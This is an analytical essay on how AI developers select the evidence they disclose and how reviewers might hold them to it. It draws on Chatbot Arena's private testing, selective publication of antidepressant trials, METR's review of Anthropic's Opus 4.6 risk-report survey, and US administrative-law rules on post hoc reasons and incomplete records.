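In these models, a seller who withholds information earns less because buyers pay less. An outside reviewer of an AI system may have no similar way to penalize a developer for withholding information. If the developer can release the system whatever the reviewer thinks, the reviewer's suspicion alone gives the developer little reason to disclose more.

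In Dye's model, the developer cares only about its immediate rating, but Smith notes that real managers often disclose bad news, more often than the models can explain. They may want a reputation for candor or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet. AI developers could have the same motives, so some curated records may include bad news.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The clearest case of selection among AI results comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity rather than safety. Users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Developers and journalists have followed the leaderboard closely.

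In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and then published the score of only one. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they traced 27 private versions to Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for tasks with images.

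A score reflects both a model's quality and luck in who voted and which models it was compared with. A developer that publishes the best of many scores therefore tends to publish one raised by luck. To measure the luck alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

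LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer exploits that noise by publishing the higher score. The margins were roughly 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

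The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect in practice. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation but reported its results inconsistently. In a summary, they wrote that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text they wrote that testing twenty raises it by about 50. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much the simulated versions differed, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In its own analysis, LMArena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues could not measure what Meta or Google had gained because they never saw the private scores.

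Part of any gain is legitimate, because a developer that tries 27 versions and releases the one people like best has probably released a better model. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers do this, and that new votes after release soon remove the effect of luck. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticized, and they disclosed this in the paper.

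LMArena also defended itself by saying that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that companies could still try dozens of versions and leave the other scores unpublished. As a partial fix, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

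Thousands of strangers keep voting on a chatbot after its release, and their votes gradually outweigh any lucky early ones. Safety results rarely get this kind of correction. A test result in a system card usually stays as the developer reported it unless an outsider with enough access repeats the test. If the developer tried several versions of a safeguard and reported the one that did best, there would be no stream of new results to correct for luck in that figure.

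### Antidepressant trials and the regulator's files

To measure what selection hides, researchers must compare the published evidence with all the evidence. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) could do this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* because drug companies must tell the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial they intend to use in seeking approval and specify in advance how they will analyze the data. The agency therefore had a file of trials and planned methods that did not depend on the results.

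The researchers studied 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The FDA's files contained 74 placebo-controlled trials of these drugs, with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they could not find one. They then compared the articles with the FDA's own judgments of the trials.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, contrary to the FDA | Not published |
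|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of the trials were positive.

Some trials were published but reported selectively. Each of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA highlighted a positive result, although the drug had shown no statistically significant benefit on the measure the company had chosen in advance. Nine of the 11 omitted the result on that original measure. Counting documents would not reveal this kind of selection, because it happens inside them. An AI developer could similarly run one test, score it in several ways, and report the most flattering score.

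Selection also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as the gap between the average results for drug and placebo, divided by the spread of results among patients. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. The average benefit was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the complete FDA data, an inflation of about a third. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

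Each of the 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials. Selection made a modest benefit look larger, which matters to a doctor weighing it against side effects. In the example of the twenty tests, by contrast, the full log overturned the conclusion. How much selection distorts the evidence depends on what was left out, which a reader of only the published part does not know.

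The study also did not show that drug companies had deliberately withheld bad results. Journals may have rejected some of the articles, and the researchers could not tell how often. They ignored articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished. They also looked only at whether the drugs worked, not at side effects. Reporting bias also affects other treatments. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a literature review, found examples involving about 50 treatments for 40 conditions.

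### Can an expert allow for selection?

Experienced reviewers know that developers choose what to show them and can sensibly give that evidence less weight, but it is hard to decide how much less when they don't know how many tests the developer ran. Their knowledge of the field helps, because they may notice that a standard test is missing or that a developer has switched to an easier version.

In the earlier example, a report of five passes meant a 95% chance of safety if the developer had run five tests and about 50% if it had run twenty. If the reviewer thinks these two numbers of tests equally likely, the chance of safety is 61%, which is lower than the 73% average of the two figures. This is because an unsafe model hardly ever passes five tests out of five, so if the model is unsafe, the report almost certainly came from a developer that ran twenty. Even if the reviewer is 90% sure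 that the developer ran only five, the chance of safety falls from 95% to 83%.

If the reviewer treated every report of five passes as if it came from twenty tests, an honest developer that ran only five tests and passed them all would get no credit. Developers with no evidence in Dye's model have the same problem. They receive a low rating because they look the same as developers that are hiding unfavorable evidence.

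Asking for more passes helps if the reviewer knows how many tests were run. A developer that runs twenty tests and shows fifteen passes gives strong evidence of safety, even if it selected those fifteen, because an unsafe model would pass fifteen or more only about 2% of the time. The chance that the model is safe is then 98%. But if the developer ran forty tests, an unsafe model would pass at least fifteen 96% of the time, and the same report would leave the chance of safety at about 51%. No fixed number of passes is convincing unless the reviewer also knows an upper limit on the number of tests.

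People do not discount selected evidence enough, even when they know how much there was to select from. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this on 414 students in New York. One student, the sender, saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some lettered balls drawn from it. The letter A was most common in the red urn and D in the yellow. The sender could show a second student, the receiver, one ball, or up to three in other sessions. The receiver then guessed how likely it was that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers when it was more accurate. Both knew how many balls the sender had to choose from.

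In theory, selection can improve communication. The researchers predicted how closely guesses would follow the urn's true color, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For a sender showing three balls, the prediction was 0.70 if the sender had only those three and 0.85 if the sender could choose from ten. A sender who cannot find three balls with good letters among ten probably has a yellow urn, so a poor message becomes more revealing. With fifty balls, the prediction fell to 0.24 because almost anyone can find three good letters among fifty.

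Most senders showed the best letters they had. Receivers became more skeptical as the number of balls rose, but not enough, and their guesses were too high in every version of the experiment. A minority of senders refused to show misleadingly good letters when the urn was yellow, which made messages somewhat more informative than the theory predicted. When senders had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they nearly always showed as many as the rules allowed, so requiring them to show three would have changed almost nothing. A rule requiring developers to publish a fixed number of test results could fail in the same way.

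The receivers were students playing for about $30, and professional reviewers might do better. But the experiment also gave them information that reviewers of AI usually lack. Farina and colleagues told everyone the total number of balls so that mistakes would come from poor reasoning and not from a wrong guess. In another laboratory study, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two facts instead of one revealed more bad news, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one. The receivers did not become more suspicious.

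Statistical checks do not reliably detect missing results. Medical researchers often plot each trial's result against its size and look for a lopsided pattern, which can appear when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied this check to the published trials of the same 12 drugs and found no lopsided pattern for any of them, although nearly a third of the trials were missing. Turner and colleagues had warned that no available test could reliably detect selective reporting or rule it out.

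*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) proves that even perfect reasoning has limits. In one of its examples, a seller's product is equally likely to be good or bad. The buyer gains 1 from accepting a good product, loses 3 from accepting a bad one, and gets nothing by refusing, so it will accept only if the chance that the product is good is at least 75%. The seller can run several tests and show whichever results it likes. The buyer doesn't know how many tests the seller can run, but it knows the probability of each number and allows for this correctly.

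In the outcome that is best for the seller, the seller repeats the same test as often as it can and shows a favorable result if it gets one. It designs the test so that, after the buyer's discount, a favorable result leaves exactly a 75% chance that the product is good. The buyer accepts every good product and a third of the bad ones. The buyer judges the odds correctly every time, but its gains of 1 on each good product and losses of 3 on each bad one cancel out on average, so it does no better than if it had refused everything without looking at the tests.

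## Reasons given at the time and reasons given later

A party that compiles its own record can also try to improve it afterward by replacing a weak reason with a better one. Lawyers call the new reason, which the decision-maker did not give at the time, a post hoc rationalization. Courts generally refuse to uphold an agency's decision on such a reason, even if it is a good one and nobody suspects the agency of hiding its real motive. Reviewers of AI developers have no settled rule on this, and a 2026 review of Anthropic showed why they may need one.

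### The managers' shares in *Chenery*

The courts' rule comes from a dispute over the reorganization of the Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned utilities in thirteen states. Between 1937 and 1940 its managers sent the Securities and Exchange Commission a series of reorganization plans. While the Commission considered them, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the last plan, these shares would have been converted into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission approved the plan only after the company amended it so that the managers would surrender the shares for what they had paid, plus 4 percent interest.

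The Commission accepted that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price. It based its order on earlier court decisions, which it believed barred people in a position of trust from trading in the company's shares during a reorganization. The U.S. Supreme Court found in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) that those decisions contained no such ban.

By then the Commission had a better argument, and it told the justices that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that its long experience with such cases justified a strict rule. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the majority, agreed that the Commission had broad power to stop abuses of this kind. But the Commission had not relied on its experience when it issued the order, and the Court had to judge the order by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done." The Court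 sent the case back to the Commission.

Frankfurter gave two reasons for this rule. First, Congress had entrusted the policy judgment to the Commission, so a court that upheld the order on the basis of a policy the Commission never adopted would be making that judgment itself. Second, a court cannot review a decision without knowing the considerations behind it. He acknowledged that appeals courts affirm a trial court's correct judgment even if the judge gave the wrong reason, because it would be wasteful to send the case back for the same result. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts also uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. The rule for agencies is therefore unusually strict.

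Three justices dissented. Hugo Black thought the Commission's reasons were already clear enough and complained that the ruling would only make it "use more words." He was largely right in this case, as the Commission reexamined the matter, rewrote its reasoning and reached the same result. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result in 1947, in an opinion by Frank Murphy, who had joined Black's dissent.

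### Affidavits and a second memo

Unlike the agency in *Chenery*, Secretary of Transportation John Volpe gave no explanation when he approved a highway through Overton Park in Memphis, Tennessee. Federal law allowed him to approve the route only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit harm to the park. He issued no findings on either point. When opponents sued, the government submitted affidavits, written for the lawsuit, stating that Volpe had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. The trial court ruled for the government and the appeals court affirmed two to one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1971).

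In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the affidavits as post hoc rationalizations and told the trial court to review the record Volpe had in front of him. If that record did not show why Volpe had approved the route, the trial court could still question officials or accept new findings from the department. The Supreme Court warned that such findings would be partly a post hoc rationalization and should be viewed critically. It took the same approach two years later in *Camp v. Pitts*, letting the Comptroller explain his refusal of the bank charter but holding him to the reason he had given at the time.

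It is hard to tell an explanation of the original reason from a new reason. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned DACA, a program that had protected from deportation about 700,000 people who arrived in the United States as children. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the department, ended the program because the Attorney General had advised her that it was unlawful. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this explanation inadequate but thought the department might be able to repair it, as the court recounted in *Trustees of Princeton University v. United States of America* (2018). Nine months after Duke's decision, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a second memo in which she let the decision stand and added policy reasons, such as the value of sending a clear message about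 enforcing immigration law.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the department could either explain more fully what Duke had been thinking in 2017 or make a new decision for new reasons, following the procedures for a new decision. Nielsen had chosen not to make a new decision, so she could only elaborate on Duke's reasons, but most of the reasons she gave bore little relation to Duke's. Chief Justice John Roberts added that if agencies could keep changing their reasons, challengers and courts would have to chase a moving target.

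Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the rule should exclude arguments that lawyers invent during a lawsuit, not an official explanation from the head of the agency. He found Nielsen's memo a reasonable justification for ending the program, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case. *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (Eidelson, 2020) defends the majority, though Eidelson had co-written a brief for some of the challengers. The disagreement matters for AI because a developer's later explanation usually resembles Nielsen's memo more than a lawyer's argument. It comes from the people responsible for the decision, and they may sincerely believe it.

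### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The company's safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The concern was that AI able to do research could speed up progress in AI or weapons so much that no one could manage the risks.

Anthropic had expected to rule out this ability with tests, but the model did too well on them. The *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, where a score under 0.6 would have counted as evidence that it fell short of an entry-level researcher. On one task, the model sped up computer code 427-fold with special software around it, against a threshold of 300. The company described its case for ruling out the ability as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that its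 decision rested primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff.

The survey asked whether better tools and supporting software could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven employees thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely." It reported in the system card that they had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some had also given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help.

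Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relied on the same survey, along with the test results and a rough measure of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold and described weaknesses they had noticed, such as the model's inability to manage a loosely defined, week-long task by itself. It did not mention the five original answers, which were publicly available in the system card. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

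In May 2026 METR, the nonprofit that had reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage, published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which raises several problems with the survey. The most serious is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely," defined as a chance under 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. Even if all 16 had chosen it immediately and judged the odds perfectly, the result would have been compatible with a risk far above "very low."

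METR also objected to the wording. The survey's title and opening line told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule the ability in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see." The sample was small, at sixteen people. Even if they had been chosen at random and had all answered "unlikely," the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 17% of the staff disagreeing. METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge AI's effects on their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. But those programmers overrated AI, so the trial gives no particular reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated the model.

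The follow-up conversations could also have biased the result. Employees who had answered "unlikely" may have misread the question just as often, but nobody asked them to reconsider, so any correction could only make the total more reassuring. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different." METR replied that the accurate count was fifteen employees who put the chance under 50% and one who gave no direct answer.

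METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up research dangerously without doing all of it. If models ran every experiment and wrote all the code while people only chose the direction, progress might still accelerate enormously. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

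METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the release. METR had run its own tests of the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated much of any dangerous field of research.

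### Why METR published two reviews

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk report on March 6 and sent the company a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it gave Anthropic two finished versions. The original assessed the risk report as it stood that day, and the updated version assessed the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it in response to the criticism.

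The updated version drops two objections. One was the miscounted answer, which METR had rated a significant issue. The other was minor. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's supporting software, but Anthropic's report left out "modest", which slightly overstated the result. METR kept its other criticisms and its overall judgment.

On its website, METR recommended the original version because it covered the report as METR had received it. The choice matters to anyone who reads only the summary. In the original summary, METR reports a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. In the updated one, METR reports no issues with the presentation and explains in a footnote that this assumes a correction. Both versions have an appendix listing the differences.

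METR (2026) had also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that March. In an October 2025 pilot, by contrast, the report and the review both went through several revisions as Anthropic supplied more evidence (METR 2025). Revising both documents together may produce a better report, but outsiders can less easily see how strong the developer's argument was before the reviewer helped improve it.

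*Regents* distinguishes a fuller explanation of an old reason from a new reason, which helps to sort the changes. Correcting the count from sixteen to fifteen would be a fuller explanation, because it would describe the original evidence more accurately. Adding METR's tests or the months of public use would give a new reason. Some of the material that Anthropic sent METR privately is harder to classify, including examples of the model's mistakes and its results on a general index of capabilities. METR found this material helpful, but not enough to settle the question. It could support the February decision if Anthropic had it in February, but METR lists it without dates.

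### A safe model and a sound decision

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion after finding the evidence for it inadequate. Whether a model is safe is a different question from whether its developer had good grounds for thinking so when it released the model. METR assessed these questions separately by giving each of Anthropic's main claims one rating for the quality of the analysis and another for whether METR agreed. On the claim that the risk was very low, it found significant issues with the analysis but still marked "agree," because its test for agreement allowed evidence from any source.

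The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had drawn a similar distinction in *Claude Opus 4.6*, soon after the release. He was alarmed that Anthropic could no longer rely on its tests and had gone ahead based on a staff survey. He also complained that outside testers had only days. But he wrote that he would probably have been comfortable with the release if Anthropic had tested the model properly, and that other companies' systems were worse.

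A judge who applied *Chenery* to the February release would review the grounds for Anthropic's decision, including the test scores, the survey and anything else it had relied on, and would ignore the months of public use that followed. Given METR's criticisms, the judge might well send the decision back to Anthropic. METR's overall conclusion concerns the model's safety, so it could be correct even if Anthropic had no good reason for its decision.

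Conversely, a developer can test a model thoroughly, reason carefully and still release something dangerous, because some dangers appear only when millions of people use it. Its decision would survive a *Chenery* review even though the model was unsafe.

METR's later evidence was reasonably strong for Opus 4.6. The lack of public reports is the weaker part of it, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it, though automation of an entire field would be hard to hide. But this evidence is of little use for judging the next model. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and noted that its review did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had written in February that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. When it decides whether to release one of those, it will not have months of public use as evidence,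 and a survey with the same faults could mislead it.

### Should reviewers hold developers to their original reasons?

The argument that they should has four premises:

1. A developer must decide whether to release a model before much of the evidence about its effects exists.
2. One purpose of reviewing that decision is to learn whether the developer's methods can be trusted for its next model.
3. Good news that arrives after the release can make a poorly supported decision look sound.
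4. If developers can rely on later good news, they have less reason to gather strong evidence beforehand.

A reviewer should therefore judge a release decision on the reasons the developer gave when it made the decision.

The first premise is true of the release itself, but a release is rarely the company's last decision about a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, so each month it also decides, in effect, to keep the model available. Later evidence is a good reason for that decision. Anthropic planned to publish a risk report every three to six months, and in the February report it defended continuing to deploy its models as well as its past releases.

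The second premise matters less if the developer changes its methods. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "under 1%," and a company that adopted these changes would avoid some of the old faults. But METR could recommend the changes only because it had examined the original survey, since the outcome alone would not have revealed the faults.

Arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose that each release carries a 1% chance of disaster if the developer is careful and a 10% chance if the developer is careless. A single release without a disaster is only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely for the careful developer, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from it about which developer made it. After ten releases, the careless developer still has a 35% chance of having had no disasters, compared with 90% for the careful one. The reviewer would learn more by examining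 the evidence each developer had before its first release.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because it assumes that a bad review has consequences for the developer. A court can set aside an agency's decision, but METR could only publish its criticism, and Anthropic had kept the right to veto publication. Black's complaint also applies here. A developer that knows reviewers will hold it to its original reasons may write down every reason it can think of, and a reviewer would then have to work out which ones had mattered.

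One of Frankfurter's reasons for the rule, that a court should not take over an agency's legal authority, does not apply to AI developers. No legislature gave Anthropic the job of deciding whether Opus 4.6 was safe enough, so a reviewer who thinks of a better argument for releasing it does not take over anyone's legal authority. Frankfurter's other reason still applies, because a reviewer cannot judge how a developer made a decision without knowing the developer's grounds for it.

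The main objection is that a safety reviewer should use every fact, whenever it becomes known. Suppose the makers of Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier example, released it after sound tests, and three months later a customer showed that the model could break into hospital networks. It would be absurd for a reviewer to ignore this because nobody knew it at release. Ignoring favorable evidence can also mislead people. If METR had used only the evidence in the risk report, it would probably have told the public that it disagreed with Anthropic about the risk, even though it had good evidence that Anthropic was right. Similarly, appeals courts do not send a case back to a trial judge who reached the right result for the wrong reason.

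This objection is right about whether a model is safe, and people who want to hold developers to their original reasons can accept that. But it does not show that later facts can justify an earlier decision. *Regents* offers a way to use both kinds of evidence by treating the new reason as the basis for a new decision. Anthropic could state that it released the model in February because of the survey and the tests, and kept it available in May because of METR's results and the record of public use. Readers could then judge each decision on the evidence available when the company made it. The same approach would protect Heron's makers, because the attack on the hospital networks would be a strong reason to withdraw the model but not proof that they had been careless to release it.

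Later evidence can still reveal a weakness in the original grounds. If research showed that staff surveys regularly miss what models can do, a reviewer could fairly conclude that Anthropic's survey had been a poor guide, even if nobody could have known this in February. Later evidence may also show what a developer could have found out earlier. Anthropic could not have had data from months of public use before the release, but outsiders can test a model before then. If METR could have run its tests in January, Anthropic could have had the results when it made its decision.

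## Finding and adding what was left out

Anthropic left out five awkward survey answers, and METR could criticize the omission because Anthropic had published the answers in another document. A reviewer who suspects a gap usually has much less evidence. Courts have rules about what a challenger must show before an agency has to add missing material to its record. The rules depend on whether the agency had that material when it made its decision.

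### Completing and supplementing

Completing the record means adding material the agency had before it but left out. Supplementing it means adding material that was never before the agency, such as a study its staff never read or an expert's later analysis. In the Heron example, adding the failed break-in would complete the record, while adding a university's test of Heron from a month after the release would supplement it.

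Brandon (2018) argues in *Reforming the Extra-Record Evidence Rule in Arbitrary and Capricious Review* that completion should be the easier of the two, because a judge who reads a paper the agency already considered is not deciding the matter afresh. Trial judges in Washington already take this view. They ask the challenger for reasonable, non-speculative grounds to believe that the decision-makers considered a document, at least indirectly. It is not enough that the document was relevant and in the agency's files, and even a mention in the record may not be enough unless the agency cited the document or discussed its contents. The challenger need not prove, however, that anyone hid it on purpose.

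Supplementing the record is harder, and the exceptions that allow it differ among appeals courts. A challenger usually has to make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" or persuade the judge that the record explains too little for the court to review the decision. The same strong showing is usually required for discovery, which lets a challenger demand further documents and question officials under oath.

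Courts that confuse the two can exclude a paper that everyone agrees the agency used. Brandon describes a 2014 case in Michigan in which the challengers found that a land appraisal was missing from a record of more than 5,000 pages only when they tried to cite it. The trial court refused to add the appraisal, partly because the challengers had not shown bad faith, even though nobody disputed that Forest Service staff had reviewed it. The appeals court agreed, but also said that judges may add documents an agency left out through negligence. Brandon points out that proof of negligence could never amount to proof of bad faith.

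### The presumption of regularity

Courts presume that officials did their duty, including when they compiled the record. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets It Right* (2025) defines this presumption of regularity as the assumption that the government "follows the rules and tells the truth." *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (Gavoor and Platt, 2022) calls the presumption "elastic," and judges rarely explain how they are using it.

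A challenger must first show that the record may be incomplete. The main justification for this requirement is practical. If every challenger could demand proof that nothing was missing, courts would spend their time on what an interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for deference doctrine* (2025) calls "minutiae."

A challenger often needs the agency's files to prove that something was left out, but only the agency can search them. Brandon cites a 2013 ruling that refused a city's request for records of communications that "may or may not exist." The city could not say whether they existed without seeing the files.

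Challengers can use evidence from outside the record to show that an agency left something out. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists freedom-of-information requests, government reports, and objections or resignations by career staff as sources. An unusually fast decision or an unusually short record can also help. According to National Law Review's *Going Beyond*, the challenger doesn't need conclusive proof, but the evidence must give the judge some reason to believe misconduct occurred. This favors an agency whose staff stay quiet, because the presumption that the record is complete protects even a serious omission if nobody outside the agency learns of it.

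### The 256-page record on DACA

In 2017, when the government ended DACA, the program for people brought to the country as children, the Supreme Court had a chance to settle how complete a record must be. The government filed a 256-page record. Nearly 200 of those pages were published court opinions, which left about 60 for everything else that Acting Secretary Elaine Duke had considered, apart from internal deliberations.

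A trial judge in California ordered the government to complete the record with everything Duke had seen, everything on DACA that her advisers anywhere in government had considered, and the papers behind her predecessor's decision to keep the program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *In re United States* (2017), a petition to the Supreme Court, called this a "sweeping expansion" of the record and objected that it covered privileged White House documents.

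The government had some reason to complain, since its staff would have had to review 21,000 documents. But the judge had already looked at 84 documents that the government withheld as privileged and found that 35 were not, which gave him some reason for suspicion. Justice Breyer mentioned both figures in his dissent from an early order that paused the work, and added that administrative records often contain hundreds of thousands of documents.

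The full U.S. Supreme Court never decided whether 256 pages was enough. In *In re United States* (2017), it said that the government had "serious arguments" that parts of the order were too broad. It also said the trial judge should first have decided whether courts could review the end of DACA at all, because a ruling for the government on that point would probably have made a complete record unnecessary. He could then consider narrower additions. The next day the Ninth Circuit (2017) told him to put the order on hold.

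### A citizenship question and 12,000 more pages

Two years later, the Court decided a case in which the government itself had revealed a gap in its record. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. States, cities and advocacy groups sued, and in June the government filed a record that included the Justice Department's letter requesting the question.

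Ross then added a memo to the record at the Justice Department's urging, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In it he disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his own department had asked whether Justice would make the request. The challengers argued that the first record must therefore be incomplete. The trial judge agreed, and the two sides settled on adding more than 12,000 pages of internal papers.

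The papers showed that Ross began working toward the question about a week after he took office, and they contained no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale." The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office at the Justice Department. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General, and their letter drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff and advisers. When the Census Bureau then offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

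The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. In the same opinion, a different majority held that the evidence before Ross supported his decision and that he had explained it reasonably. A judge who had seen only the first record would therefore probably have upheld the decision.

The trial judge had ordered completion and discovery at the same hearing. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that discovery was premature because the new memo justified only completing the record, but that the added pages then justified most of the discovery in hindsight. A challenger can therefore use evidence of a gap to get the record completed, then use the completed record to show bad faith. But the first step depended on a memo that the government had chosen to file. The 12,000 added pages were also internal deliberations, which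 agencies can ordinarily leave out under the D.C. Circuit's *Oceana* rule. Gavoor and Platt (2020) note that the Supreme Court had gone decades without addressing what belongs in "the whole record".

Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. He warned that opponents of any policy can allege a hidden motive, and that courts could face endless discovery. The majority partly shared his concern and wrote that review of such an extensive record should be rare. But Roberts also wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free."

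### The presumption in 2025 and 2026

Many judges have since become less trusting. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the site had found 90 cases in which courts expressed distrust of the federal government's factual statements. The count comes from its running study, *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025). The study does not show how often judges accepted the government's word, so it cannot show what share of cases the change affects.

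*New York v. McMahon*, decided by the U.S. District Court in Massachusetts in February 2026, shows how a skeptical judge applies the rules. The Department of Education had laid off about half its staff. The department's record consisted of organizational charts, retirement forms, emailed instructions to the people affected, spreadsheets of positions, and a memo requesting a waiver. The states, school districts and unions that sued asked for more material.

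One list in the record showed no cuts at an office that then lost 12 employees. The judge refused to order papers explaining the change because nobody had shown that such papers existed. He did order the department to produce a final list of the jobs it cut, since any agency would keep one, and to add lists of the functions that the law required it to perform. A former director had sworn that managers collected the lists of functions while planning the layoffs.

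The judge also ordered the department to add the reorganization plans that a White House budget office memo had told agencies to write. The department argued that the plans were deliberative. The judge replied that they were due on March 13, 2025, two days after the department announced the layoffs, so they came after the decision. His reasoning is a little awkward, because the people who made the decision could not have had in front of them a plan written afterward.

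The department's stated reasons for the layoffs were three bullet points about efficiency, legal compliance and cost, which the judge called "a vague word salad." He ordered the department to supplement the record with anything that showed its reasoning, though some of that material, if it exists, would complete the record rather than supplement it. According to Just Security, he also allowed limited discovery because officials had said publicly that they meant to close the department.

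A court has nothing to defer to when an agency has no record. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) reasoned this way in a February case about the federal prison system, and told the parties to propose a schedule for discovery.

The Supreme Court has given mixed signals. In mid-2026, in *Trump v. Cook*, Roberts repeated his line about naiveté in explaining how courts should assess a president's stated cause for removing a Federal Reserve governor. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reads this as support for skeptical judges, but acknowledges a narrower reading, that the Court only set a high standard for removing such officials. But the Court has repeatedly sided with the administration in emergency rulings, despite claims that officials were acting irregularly.

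Challengers still have to produce the first evidence, but it has become easier to find. This is largely because senior officials now state their motives in public while their agencies give blander reasons in court, so a government that said less in public would be harder to challenge.

### The English duty of candour

When someone seeks judicial review of a public body's decision in England and Wales, the body, which knows what is in its files, owes the court a duty of candour. It must give a full and accurate account of the relevant facts and its reasoning, including facts that help the challenger. In *R v Lancashire County Council, ex parte Huddleston* (1986), Sir John Donaldson, a senior judge, said that the process should be conducted with "all the cards face upwards on the table" and that most of the cards start in the authority's hands.

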